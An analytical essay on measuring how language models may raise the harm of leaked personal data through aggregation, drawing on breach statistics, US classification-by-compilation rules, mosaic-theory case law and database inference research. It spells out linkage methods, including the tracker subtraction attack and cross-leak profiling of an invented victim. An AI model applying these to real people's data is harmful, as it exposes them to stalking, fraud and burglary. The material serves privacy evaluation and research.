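# Measuring How Language Models Raise the Harm of Already-Leaked Data Through Aggregation

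## Leaked data and what combining it changes

Breach data are records taken without permission from an organisation or a device and since traded or published. They go back nearly two decades, and nobody can withdraw them from circulation. Most single records, such as a password the owner has since changed, a delivery address or a birthday, are of little use to a criminal. They become more useful when someone works out that a name in one file and an address in another belong to the same person. *Aggregation* is combining items from several sources so that together they show or enable more than they do apart. The *mosaic effect* is the rise in sensitivity when individually harmless items are combined.

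Leaked data used to be hard to aggregate because somebody had to find the files, convert them to a common format and decide which rows described the same person. That difficulty gave people a protection that lawyers call practical obscurity. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, read messy text quickly and cheaply, so they may remove much of the protection that remains and let attackers use old leaks to target individuals. Whether they do depends on what the leaks contain and what attackers could already do with them.

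### What the leaks hold

Password lists are the simplest kind of leaked data. Each line pairs an email address with a password, and the people who compile the lists merge lines from many older breaches. A list on its own is mainly useful for credential stuffing, in which software tries each pair on other websites in case the owner reused the password. Hunt, who runs a service that tells people whether their address has leaked, writes in *Inside the Synthient Threat Data* that he cannot trace a given line to the website that lost it.

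Customer tables are copies of a company's user database, and they vary far more. Bergeron (2026), in *The Threat Behind Personal Data Leaks on the Dark Web*, counted 91 types of personal data across 2,908 leaks collected by her employer, the security vendor Flare. Nearly all held email addresses and passwords. The leak with the most types came from a dating site and held 25 types on about 27 million accounts, including drug habits, income and political views. A table like that is enough for blackmail on its own, while a typical shop's table gives a thief little more than a mailing list.

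A stealer log is the bundle of passwords, cookies and browsing records that malware copies from one infected device. According to Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), criminals prize these logs because a stolen session cookie lets them enter a website as a user who has already logged in, and the device details let them imitate the victim's machine. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of 53,896 anonymised logs from the summer of 2025, lists machine details, browser history and an inventory of the victim's files among the contents. A stealer log is therefore already partly aggregated, because one person's logins for a bank, an employer and a clinic are copied from the same computer into one folder.

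Document dumps consist of whole files, such as emails, contracts, scanned passports and personnel records. Ransomware gangs are one source, and Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes them as moving from locking up a victim's data to threatening to release it. The contents of a dump can be as damaging as anything in a database, but somebody has to read the files to find the damaging details. GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019) recounts that the background investigations hackers took from the US government's personnel office in 2015 covered mental health, drinking and gambling problems.

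Email addresses most often link one leak to another, because so many companies use them as account names. Phone numbers, usernames, government identity numbers, and full names combined with dates of birth can also link leaks. So can passwords. One person who helped Hunt check his data had three email addresses in it, all with the same set of passwords. These matches can be wrong. In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2017) matched usernames from leaked files to Google accounts, and warned that some of those accounts might be unrelated to the victim.

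### Three leaks and one person

In an invented example, Marta Lindqvist appears in three leaks, none of which contains a password, a card number or anything else she would call a secret.

| Leak | What it holds on her | What it is worth alone |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's order list | "M. Lindqvist", personal email, mobile number, home address, one pair of running shoes | About as much as an old phone book entry |
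| A fitness app's user table | A nickname, the same personal email, runs logged at 6:10 on weekdays, about 45 minutes each | The habits of an unnamed runner |
| An employer's staff list | Full name, payroll manager, work email, the same mobile number, office address | About as much as a business card |

The shop's list shares an email address with the app's table and a mobile number with the staff list. The app's table and the staff list have no field in common, so only the shop's list, the least sensitive-looking of the three, connects them. A stranger with all three files knows where a payroll manager works, where she lives, and that she is out running at half past six on a Tuesday. A burglar could use that, as could a fraudster who wants to reach the firm's payroll by contacting a named employee on her private phone.

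Someone with these records might also conclude that her runs start at her front door. This is an *inference*, a claim derived from the available records but not stated in any of them. It may be false, since she could drive to a park first.

### What attackers could do without language models

Criminals traded breach data long before they had chatbots. In 2026, Comparitech, a consumer-security website, analysed the leaked databases of four crime forums. On one forum, it counted 6,081 free leak threads and 4,386 paid ones in 2022, so criminals could often get the data without paying. (One breach can appear in many threads.) Threads offering stealer logs on the same forum rose from 4 in March 2022 to 116 in October. Police action slows the trade only briefly. Registrations on the forum's successor recovered within a quarter after each of two takedowns.

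Paid goods are cheap too. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found that one marketplace sold access to malware victims' accounts at a median price of 5 US dollars. However, Europol notes that many data brokers overstate what they have, and that some offers are fakes or outdated leaks advertised to attract attention.

Others gather the scattered files into bulk collections. Hunt received a collection of 23 billion rows that a college student had assembled from social media, forums and messaging channels. Its stealer-log portion contained 183 million distinct email addresses, 91% of which were already in Hunt's service from earlier leaks. Because of this overlap, a leak's reported size is a poor guide to how much an attacker learns from it, though a known address can still come with a new password.

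Lookup services let attackers search leaked data without obtaining the files. In January 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of a website advertised as searching 12 billion records from more than 10,000 breaches, including names, phone numbers and passwords. A day's access cost 2 dollars, according to TechNadu. The authorities later seized a similar site advertised as having seven billion records. Using such a service can take just one identifier and no technical skill. In a 2025 case, the Department of Justice alleged that an unnamed person typed a victim's username into a search tool sold on a forum, got her login for one account, and used it to stalk her and send sexual threats.

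The most recent example is in *Automated Telegram Bot Uses One Leak to Compile a Full Dossier* (Bergeron, 2026), which describes a bot that takes an email address and within seconds returns a profile of old passwords, usernames, linked phone numbers and names merged from many breaches. Bergeron estimates that a skilled analyst would have needed hours to do the same work a few years ago. Nothing in her account involves a language model, and a well-indexed database would be enough. Her employer sells monitoring against this threat, and she gives no figure for how often the profiles are right.

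By 2015, states had combined stolen data on a larger scale. Bergeron describes a campaign, attributed to Chinese state hackers, that took 21.5 million security-clearance records from the US personnel office, 78.8 million records from a health insurer and passenger data from an airline. Analysts at the time saw the thefts as a single effort to identify American intelligence staff and learn about their health problems and travel.

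Lookup services are the baseline for judging how much harm AI adds, and they already reveal a lot. Someone who types Marta's personal email into a service that holds all three leaks gets her shop order and her running times. A second search, on the phone number in the first result, brings up her job. Such a service does not connect records that share no identifier, read through a document dump, or pick out a payroll manager as a more valuable target than others on the list. A language model adds to the harm only if it does these things, or if it carries out the whole process for far more people at once.

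### What harm leaks are known to do

The best measurements of ordinary harm are almost ten years old. In the year to March 2017, Thomas and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from breaches, along with data stolen by phishing kits (ready-made fake login pages) and keyloggers (malware that records what a victim types). They checked how many of the passwords still opened the victim's Google account, then compared the odds of hijacking for the accounts that could still be opened with the odds for a random Google account.

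| How the password leaked | Share that still worked | Odds of hijacking, against a random account |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of another company | 6.9% | 11.6 times |
| Keylogger | 11.9% | 38.5 times |
| Phishing kit | 24.8% | 463.4 times |

The right-hand column applies only to people whose exposed password still worked, which excludes more than nine in ten breach victims. Its figures are multiples of a base rate that the study does not publish, so readers cannot convert 463 into a probability.

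The gap between the rows is the most relevant result for aggregation. Google challenges logins that do not resemble the owner's usual behaviour, and 83% of the phishing kits also collected the victim's location, while breaches had exposed a location for only 3.8% of victims. Thomas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to this extra information. A password is much more useful to an attacker with such context, but we cannot tell from these figures how much more, because a phished password is also fresher and has just reached someone who means to use it.

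These numbers come from one provider and from before stealer logs became common among criminals. Those logs can include live session cookies, which may let a thief into an account without the password. Newer counts tend to measure exposure. For example, Europol cites Microsoft's finding that a single infostealer had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers, but that count is little help in judging what happened to their owners.

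Bergeron describes how harm grows with each added field. With only an email address, an attacker can send a generic phishing message that most people discard. Adding a name and employer makes the message personal, and adding a manager's name can make it pass for internal mail. An old password gives the attacker something to try on company systems. A date of birth and part of a passport number may get the attacker past a bank's security questions. The sequence is plausible, but Bergeron gives no measurements to support her claim that risk grows in a way "closer to exponential". Each new leak could just as easily add less risk than the last, since a fifth leak might mostly repeat the first four.

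Tracing a loss back to a particular breach is harder still. *Personal Information* (2007), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the 24 largest breaches that the news media had reported between January 2000 and June 2005. Three showed evidence of fraud on existing accounts, and one showed evidence of fraudulent new accounts. The auditors found no clear evidence of identity theft for 18 and could not tell for the other two. They did not conclude that the 18 were harmless, because victims often do not know how a thief got their details, and a year or more can pass before anyone uses them. GAO added in its 2019 report that there is no time limit on when stolen data can be misused.

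The same report shows that the usual indicators capture little of the harm from a breach. The personnel-office breaches affected about 22 million people, and the government offered them identity-theft insurance and other services. By September 2018, about 61 of them had received a payout, averaging 1,800 dollars. This is roughly what we would expect if the thieves were spies, since espionage leaves no fraudulent charges to claim for. Insurance claims also don't capture emotional distress or damage to reputation.

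Aggregation makes harm harder to trace to a single leak, both in principle and in practice. Suppose a fraudster uses all three leaks to reach Marta. The fraudster could not have built the profile without the shop's list, yet the shop leaked only a name, contact details and a shoe order. Each company can truthfully call its leak minor. And because brokers sell the same data to several buyers, even confirming an attack may not show which copy the attacker used.

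### Uplift, and what falls outside it

*Uplift* is how much better an attacker does with an AI model than with the best tools available without it, so the result depends heavily on which tools the model is compared with. Almost any model will look alarming next to a person with a spreadsheet. The same model may add little to what a bot that returns a merged profile in seconds can do against a victim like Marta, whose records share an email address and a phone number. It may add a great deal when the victim's records share no such identifiers.

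Some uplift does not come from combining leaks. Europol cites research in which phishing messages from language models drew significantly more clicks than messages that people had probably written. A model could achieve that from a single leaked row by writing better, and it could also extract addresses from a garbled order list more accurately than older software. *Aggregation uplift* is the part that comes from combining sources, and an evaluator can isolate it by comparing results when the model analyses the same leaks together and one at a time. The distinction matters because every new leak may make the old ones more dangerous if the gain comes from combination, while the number of leaks in circulation hardly matters if it comes from better writing.

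Memorisation is a separate problem from aggregation. A model can memorise personal details from its training data and later repeat them to a stranger. The model is then the source of the leak, and its developer can respond by filtering the training data. In aggregation, the attacker supplies the leaked files. A model whose training data never included Marta's name could still join her three records, so filtering that data would not protect her.

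## When governments treat a compilation as more secret than its parts

Governments also hold papers that are harmless individually but revealing together. The United States has a written test for deciding when that happens. Officials there may treat a collection as secret even though no single item in it is, which is called *classification by compilation*. The test is useful for thinking about breach data because officials must identify what the combination adds. American courts have often accepted a looser version of the idea without this step.

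### The added-association test

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the presidential order on national security secrets, says officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". The association must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. NASA's version of the rule, which LegalFix's *Compilation* reproduces, adds that a compilation is an aggregate of *pre-existing* unclassified items. An analyst who writes a new secret into a report has therefore not made a compilation, even if the rest of the report comes from public papers.

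Under the standards for classification, an official needs original classification authority, which is the power to declare something secret for the first time. The US government must own, produce or control the information, and the information must belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. The official must also expect disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Expected damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, and no official may classify information to avoid embarrassment.

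Size alone counts for nothing under this test. A thousand unclassified documents that reveal nothing new when someone reads them together stay unclassified, while two short ones may qualify as Secret. (Some newer rules on bulk personal data do depend on how many people a dataset covers.)

The order is almost 17 years old and still in force. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order defines the rules. ISOO's list of notices, with entries up to 4 November 2026, still includes its 2017 notice on compilations and does not mark it as cancelled.

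### How an official applies the test

Suppose a catering order shows forty extra meals a day at a remote airfield from 3 March. A training calendar shows that a forty-person bomb-disposal unit will be away from its base from the same date, but the destination is blank. Neither document is secret, but anyone who reads both can guess where the unit is going.

An official with these papers would write out the association as a sentence: "This unit will be at this airfield from 3 March." The official would then check that neither paper reveals this alone, identify its category (military operations), and describe the damage. For example, an enemy might attack the airfield, or plant bombs near the base while the specialists are away. If the official cannot complete every step, the papers stay unclassified, even if the combination seems risky.

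Few people are authorised to classify information for the first time, which is called an original decision. Most staff can only classify derivatively, by carrying over a marking from an existing document or following a classification guide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports that agencies recorded 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with usable figures. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance* summarises the 2017 notice on compilations, which explains when a compilation needs an original decision and who must make it. If a guide lists "unit plus destination" as secret, a clerk who joins the two can apply the marking. If no guide mentions the association, the clerk has to protect the papers and send them to the responsible agency, which has 30 days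 to decide.

Officials who classify a compilation must document the decision. The Obama administration's order requires them to record the level, their identity, a date or event for declassification and a concise reason that cites the category. It also requires marks showing which portions of a document are classified. In a compilation, every paragraph is marked unclassified even though the page as a whole is classified, so the implementing regulation, 32 CFR 2001.24, requires clear instructions on when the portions together make a classified compilation and when they do not. The Defense Department's information security manual, DoDM 5200.01, also calls for a written explanation of the basis for classifying the compilation. In the invented case, the classifier could note that the unit and the airfield are Secret together but unclassified separately. Without that note, a recipient would not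 know which line to remove before passing the document on.

Written reasons let other people with clearance check a claim, but officials often apply the system badly. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague, and describes the CIA overruling the State Department after it approved documents for release. Members of the public can ask for a declassification review and appeal the result, but the final appeals panel has more than 1,200 cases waiting. ISOO reports that over half are there because an agency missed its deadline.

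In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot of an AI-based classification system, after an Air Force notice described high error rates and frequent over-classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Lawrence also raises the "aggregate" problem that an adversary may piece together something sensitive from separate declassified items, which faster declassification could supply sooner.

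The government's guidance on AI tools has a related gap. In March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that connect to the internet or lack the required accreditation. The guidance does not address an employee who gives such a system fifty unclassified documents that together reveal a secret. Checking each document's label would not catch this, because the secret emerges only when the documents are combined.

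### The mosaic argument in court

Section 1.7(e) deals with a collection that officials can examine. In court, the government often argues that an agency should be allowed to withhold one harmless-looking item because an adversary may already hold the others. This argument is harder to check because nobody in the courtroom knows which other items the adversary has, and the agency may not know either.

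An appeals court made an early version of this argument in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, wanted to publish about the agency, and the government sued to enforce his secrecy agreement. The court upheld the CIA's right to review his writing for classified material. It reasoned that the significance of one item often depends on knowing many others, so something that seems trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. It concluded that judges were poorly placed to second-guess classification decisions.

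The mosaic metaphor comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their international messages. The National Security Agency refused to confirm whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages. The plaintiffs thought a yes or no could hardly endanger anyone, but the court disagreed, comparing modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces. Without the agency's confirmation, the plaintiffs could not prove that it had wronged them.

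The Supreme Court adopted the reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records. The requesters wanted to know which institutions and researchers had taken part in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, because an observer might use them to identify the researchers. This argument is quite concrete, since someone could plausibly identify a researcher from a university's name and a list of its staff. But the Court also said that the CIA's director knows "the whole picture" and judges do not, which government lawyers could later argue in almost any case.

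*Sims* rested on a law that protects intelligence sources, so the CIA did not have to pass the added-association test. FOIA has a separate exemption for classified records, which must be "in fact properly classified" under the executive order (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*). Someone who challenges a classified compilation can at least ask whether the agency followed section 1.7(e).

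The argument spread after the attacks of September 2001. The government detained hundreds of non-citizens and closed the deportation hearings of those it considered of special interest to its investigation. An FBI official told the courts that knowing how one person entered the country might reveal little, but knowing how every detainee entered would show a terrorist group which routes worked. Newspapers sued, and two appeals courts disagreed within weeks of each other.

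In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the court accepted that the danger could be real but rejected the blanket closure. It saw no limit to the government's reasoning, which could justify closing any hearing, including a criminal trial. It wanted judges to decide case by case. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), a divided court allowed the closures. The majority conceded that the FBI's account was somewhat speculative but deferred to it. The Supreme Court declined to settle the conflict.

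A year later, *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) concerned a compilation in the ordinary sense, a list of the detainees' names. Detainees could give out their own names, but the majority accepted that a complete official list could show an enemy how the investigation was going. Judge David Tatel dissented, objecting that the court had deferred to the government without making it justify withholding all the names.

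### Pozen's criticism and the government's reply

David Pozen published the best-known critique in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that harmless pieces can combine into something dangerous, and called the theory "essentially valid", but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could prove wrong. If an agency need not say which other pieces matter, or what they would show, no evidence can count against its claim. An agency could also make the same claim about any document, and so hide whatever it would rather not release. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims much more closely.

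The government replies that a judge sees only one document, while an intelligence agency knows what foreign services are looking for and what they have already learned. Explaining the danger in open court could also reveal the missing connection to an adversary. This reply has some force, but it is a better argument for explaining in private than for not explaining at all, and FOIA allows judges to inspect records in private. The agency's view is also incomplete, because the agency rarely knows everything an adversary holds.

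I think Pozen has the better of this dispute as far as evidence goes, and his objection applies equally to claims about breach data.

A warning that an old leak "becomes dangerous in combination" has the same defect if it specifies neither the other leaks nor the result of combining them. An evaluator is in a much better position than a judge to check such a claim, because an evaluator can assemble all the files and see what they reveal.

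### Practical obscurity

While the mosaic cases protect the state's secrets, a parallel line of cases beginning with *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) protects individuals. Journalists had used FOIA to request the FBI's criminal-history summary, or rap sheet, on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Any arrests or convictions it listed would mostly have been public already, in courthouses and police stations. The journalists argued that Medico could have no privacy interest in public facts.

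The Supreme Court ruled against them. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The justices described the scattered records as having *practical obscurity*, and held that releasing the summary would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The added-association test would not have produced this result so easily, because a rap sheet may reveal no new relationship between its entries. The harm comes from saving the reader the search. Aggregation can therefore do damage either by revealing something new or by making existing information easier to find, and section 1.7(e) covers only the former.

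The ruling limits only what federal agencies release under FOIA and does not stop a private company from collecting the records from courthouses. Withholding the official copy also achieves little once anyone can assemble the same summary in a minute.

Courts have since applied similar reasoning to police surveillance. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), an appeals court held that four weeks of continuous GPS tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment, although each journey took place on public roads. The court reasoned that a stranger might see one trip but nobody would see them all, and that together the trips reveal habits a single trip does not. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that police had attached a device to the car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a week or more of phone-location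 records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objects that this mosaic theory gives police no clear point at which lawful observation becomes a search. An evaluator who counts leaks would have the same trouble identifying which leak made the combined data harmful.

The EU's highest court went further in *Google Spain* (2014) by placing a duty on a private company that connected the information. Mario Costeja González objected that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction connected with his debts. The court observed that a search engine gives anyone a structured profile of a person, using information that would otherwise be very hard to connect. It held that Google could be required to remove such links from searches for a person's name, making the pages harder to connect to that person, even where the newspaper had published them lawfully and could keep them online.

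### Applying the test to Marta's records

Marta Lindqvist's three leaks do not meet the American test as written, because the US government does not control a shop's order list and her running times are not a national security matter. The test becomes usable if we replace damage to the nation with harm to a person and keep the rest of its structure.

| Leaks read together | Added association | Possible damage |
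|---|---|---|
| Shop and staff list | A named payroll manager's home address | Fraud or intimidation at home |
| Shop and fitness app | The weekday running times of someone at a known address | Burglary |
| Fitness app and staff list | None, as they share no identifier | None from combining them |
| All three | When a payroll manager is likely to be out running, and where she lives | Burglary or coercion aimed at her because of her job |

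No single leak in the table reveals any of these associations, but two leaks are enough for much of the harm. The full set mainly helps a criminal choose Marta over other runners, so an evaluator who attributed all the harm to the full set would overstate what the third leak added. It is better to look for the smallest set of leaks that reveals each association.

The test also excludes some alarming material, such as bulk collections that only repeat older leaks and the dating-site table in Bergeron's collection, which is dangerous on its own.

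Evaluators can take three requirements from the order: naming the new association, showing that no single item reveals it, and stating the damage. They also need to decide what counts as an item, which the order leaves open. A stealer log is one item if the unit is a file but a large compilation if the unit is a saved login, and the choice changes how much harm is attributed to aggregation. The order also leaves open whether an inferred association is true. An inference such as the one about where Marta's runs start may be false, so an evaluator needs to know the right answer before crediting a model with finding it.

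The order's remedy does not work for breach data. Classification controls release, so an official who spots a dangerous pairing can hold back one of the papers, but nobody can hold back data that has already leaked. The same limit applies to the government's own papers. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency may reclassify information after an authorised public release only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention. The order also provides that a leak does not automatically declassify anything, so officials must keep protecting information that outsiders have already read. That duty binds people who work for the government, not the criminals who hold Marta's records.

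## Inference and aggregation in database security

Government officials who classify documents decide which ones to keep apart. From the 1970s, computer scientists tried to build similar decisions into databases that hold both secret and harmless facts and serve people who may see only some of them. They worried most about an authorised user who could work out a forbidden answer by asking only permitted questions. Nearly all their defences depend on someone controlling access to the data, but their account of how facts combine applies even without that control.

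### A deduction and a label

In 1996, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed the field for the US National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report* and distinguished two problems. *Inference* is a problem when a user deduces highly classified information from less classified data they are allowed to see. *Aggregation*, in this field's narrower sense, is a problem when the owner of some data classifies a collection more highly than any item in it.

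Aggregation problems come in two forms. In data association, the link between items is sensitive. For example, a list of employees and a list of salaries may both be open, while the fact that a particular employee earns a particular salary is not. Marta Lindqvist's job and home address are a pair of this kind. In cardinal aggregation, the items are all of one type, and the owner worries about how many of them someone has.

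The usual example of cardinal aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, for which Ashby and colleagues cite Lunt (1989), in *Aggregation and Inference*. Each entry is unclassified, because outsiders sometimes need to call someone at the agency, but the whole directory is secret. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the agency is trying to hide the total number of staff, the size of each department, or the names of people with special skills. Finding out each of these requires different entries. For example, someone who wants the size of one department needs only that department's entries.

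Many supposed aggregation problems turn out to be inference problems once the data's owner specifies what must stay secret. Lunt recorded this argument in her summary of a 1991 workshop, printed in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993). One speaker had found army rules that classified any set of more than five records as secret but left smaller sets unclassified. Some participants replied that the army was protecting whatever a reader could infer from the records. If so, five is an arbitrary limit, because the number of records does not determine what they reveal. Ashby and colleagues had the same difficulty setting a limit for an invented company whose employees' degrees, taken together, would reveal its critical technologies. They asked whether the limit should be ten employees, ten per cent of them, or everyone with blue eyes.

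The quantity of data sometimes matters because many records together can reveal a secret that one record does not. A saboteur learns very little from a report that one telephone circuit has failed, but may learn from a list of every failed circuit that the whole network now depends on a single line.

The argument does not cover every case. A complete staff directory also gives a foreign intelligence service a list of people to approach, which it can use without deducing anything. The harm here comes from the saved effort, as it did with the FBI's rap sheets. An evaluator of breach data would need to measure the two harms differently, by checking whether an attacker reached a new and true fact for the first and counting the usable records the attacker obtained for the second.

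### Subtracting two permitted answers

Statistical databases release totals and are supposed to keep individual records private, but totals for small enough groups can expose individuals. *Security Control Method For Databases* (1989) quotes an account in which the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 Illinois doctors in 1963, broken down so finely by category, specialty and area that readers could identify individual doctors.

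*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that even if a database refuses questions about very small groups, a user can work out the answers by subtracting one permitted answer from another. Its example is an invented college database of twelve people, five of them women.

| Name | Position | Salary (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics professor | 25 |
| Dodd | Computer science professor | 15 |
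| Flynn | Statistics professor | 22 |
| Irons | Computer science student | 3 |
| Knapp | Mathematics professor | 25 |

Users cannot see these rows. They can only ask for the number of people in a group, or for a total such as the group's combined salary. The database refuses any question that matches fewer than two people or more than ten. The upper limit is needed because subtracting the total salary of everyone except Dodd from the total for everyone would reveal her salary, just as a question about her alone would.

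Suppose an attacker knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor and wants to find her salary. The database rejects a direct query because it matches only one person. The attacker instead asks how many women are in the database and how many of them are not computer science professors. Both queries are permitted, and they return 5 and 4, so Dodd must be the only female computer science professor. The attacker then asks for the total salary of each group, gets $90,000 and $75,000, and subtracts to find that Dodd earns $15,000.

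In general, the attacker splits a description of the victim into two parts, A and B. Here A is "woman" and B is "computer science professor". The group "A but not B" is called a *tracker*, and any total for the victim equals the total for A minus the total for the tracker. The attack depends on outside knowledge. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in computer science would find two matches, Dodd and Irons, and could learn that one of them earned $15,000 but not which.

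Denning and colleagues then removed the need to design a tracker for each victim. If the database holds *n* people and refuses groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*, any group T with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will serve for every victim. The seven men will do here. For a victim C,

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone).

The first two totals on the right count C twice and everybody else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves C. The men plus Dodd earn 119, the women (including Dodd) earn 90, and everyone earns 194, so the result is again 119 + 90 − 194 = 15. The attacker can get the total for everyone by adding the men's total to the women's, so every question in the sum is permitted.

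This general tracker cannot exist if *k* is more than a quarter of *n*. But with a limit that high, the college database would refuse any question about fewer than four people or more than eight. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe size limits make a database useless for statistics without making its records safe.

### Remembering what users have seen

A size limit fails because the software checks each question separately. The software can instead keep a history of each user's questions and refuse the one that would complete an inference. Ashby and colleagues describe a project that did this. When people with low clearance had opened enough files to reveal a secret, the system raised the classification of the next answer.

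Query histories are cumbersome to keep and search, and they are useful only for finding patterns that someone has thought to look for. A patient attacker can also wait until old logs are deleted. Collusion is a worse problem. If one employee asks for the women's total salary and a colleague asks for the same total without computer science professors, the attack won't show up in either person's history.

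In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) proposed letting a database's owner define a sensitive set of data and limit how much of it each user may see. According to Ashby and colleagues, the method counts distinct records, so requesting the same record again does not count toward the limit. It also counts some indirect requests. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a request about the division counts toward the limit for the building. The method works only for a single table and simple conditions.

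A cruder version divides the data in advance. Suppose a thousand records become sensitive once someone holds more than 300 of them. The owner can split them into ten blocks of a hundred and let each user open three. This blocks a user who legitimately needs a record from a fourth block. It also doesn't prevent collusion, since four users who pool their blocks can obtain all thousand records.

In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a rule from finance that also relies on histories. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. The system therefore groups files by company, and groups competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A user may open a file in either of two cases:

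- The user has already opened files from that company.
- The user has opened nothing from any company in that class.

A new analyst can read the files of Oil Company A or Oil Company B, but not both. The analyst can still read a bank's files, because banks are in a different class. A second rule restricts writing, because otherwise an analyst could copy Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B might read them.

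Ashby and colleagues point out that this is not strictly an aggregation rule, since nobody classifies the two companies' plans more highly together than apart. Still, if one operator held the shop's order list and Marta's employer's staff list, and put them in the same class, the mechanism would stop any single user from opening both and connecting her job to her home. But Brewer and Nash acknowledge that the system can take account only of what a user has read there, not what the user learned elsewhere. They also leave inference aside by assuming that a company's data can be disguised well enough for general use.

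### Searching for inference channels in advance

Designers can also look for *inference channels* before anyone queries the database. An inference channel is a route from data a user may see to data the user may not see. In Burns's collection, Garvey, Lunt and Stickel distinguish three kinds by how much the user has to add. A logical channel is a complete proof from stored data. An abductive channel is a proof that works once the user supplies a missing assumption. A probabilistic channel exists when users are likely enough to know the missing facts that the risk exceeds an acceptable limit.

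In the same collection, Jajodia gives the example of an aircraft whose destination is secret but whose fuel load is not. Anyone who knows how much fuel each destination requires can narrow down where the aircraft is going. If many destinations require the same amount, the owner may accept the risk rather than give every fuel handler a security clearance.

SRI built a tool called DISSECT to find inference channels automatically. It searched a database's structure for pairs of tables connected by two or more routes with different classifications. Suppose the table linking clients to projects is secret, but open tables link each project to a manager and each manager to a client. DISSECT would flag the open route. A person then had to decide whether the two routes revealed the same relationship, which they might not if a manager had several clients. If they did, the tool could raise the classification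 of some fields to close the channel.

Raising the classification of some data can open a new inference channel elsewhere, and classifying something the public already knows is of little use. Leaving a field blank can also attract attention. NSA's *Inference and Cover Stories* gives the example of an unidentified cargo, and describes listing a false one instead, such as food in place of weapons.

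Outside knowledge is a deeper difficulty. Many researchers adopted a *closed-world assumption*, considering only inferences from some facts in the database to others, but real users also know things that are not in the database. For example, a designer might put names in one table and salaries in another, and keep the table that links them secret. The designer later adds start dates to the salary table so that analysts can study pay by length of service. A colleague who remembers that only one person joined in the first week of March can now find that person's salary. Searching the database alone would not reveal this channel, because it depends on what the colleague remembers. Ashby and colleagues concluded that no general solution to the inference problem is possible, because nobody can account for all outside knowledge and human reasoning.

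### Two safe releases that fail together

The outside knowledge may come from another organisation's equally careful release. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) studied organisations that independently publish anonymised data about some of the same people. Many of these organisations used *k-anonymity*, which blurs details such as age and postcode until each person matches at least *k* − 1 others in the file on those details.

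In their invented example, two hospitals in one city publish patient records. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives, and that she recently visited both hospitals. Four patients in the first hospital's records could be Alice: one has AIDS, one has heart disease, and two have a viral infection. Six patients in the second hospital's records could be her, and each has AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns that Alice has AIDS.

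Each release meets its privacy guarantee when taken alone. The first leaves three possible conditions and the second leaves four, but only one is possible under both. The attack works because the hospitals publish exact diagnoses and the employer can tell which group Alice belongs to. Ganta and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on two census databases and found that k-anonymity and two of its refinements were vulnerable. They did not call this a flaw in those methods, which were not designed for independent releases. The experiments used anonymised data, but breach data often include names, so an attacker does not have to work out which group a person belongs to.

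*Differential privacy* limits the damage from combining releases. A differentially private method adds random noise to its results, so that any result is almost as likely whatever one person's record contains. Formally, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S, the method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Smaller values of the privacy-loss parameter, ε (epsilon), give stronger protection. If two hospitals add their noise independently, the probability of a particular pair of results is the product of the two separate probabilities. The limits e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ therefore multiply to give e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the parameters add.

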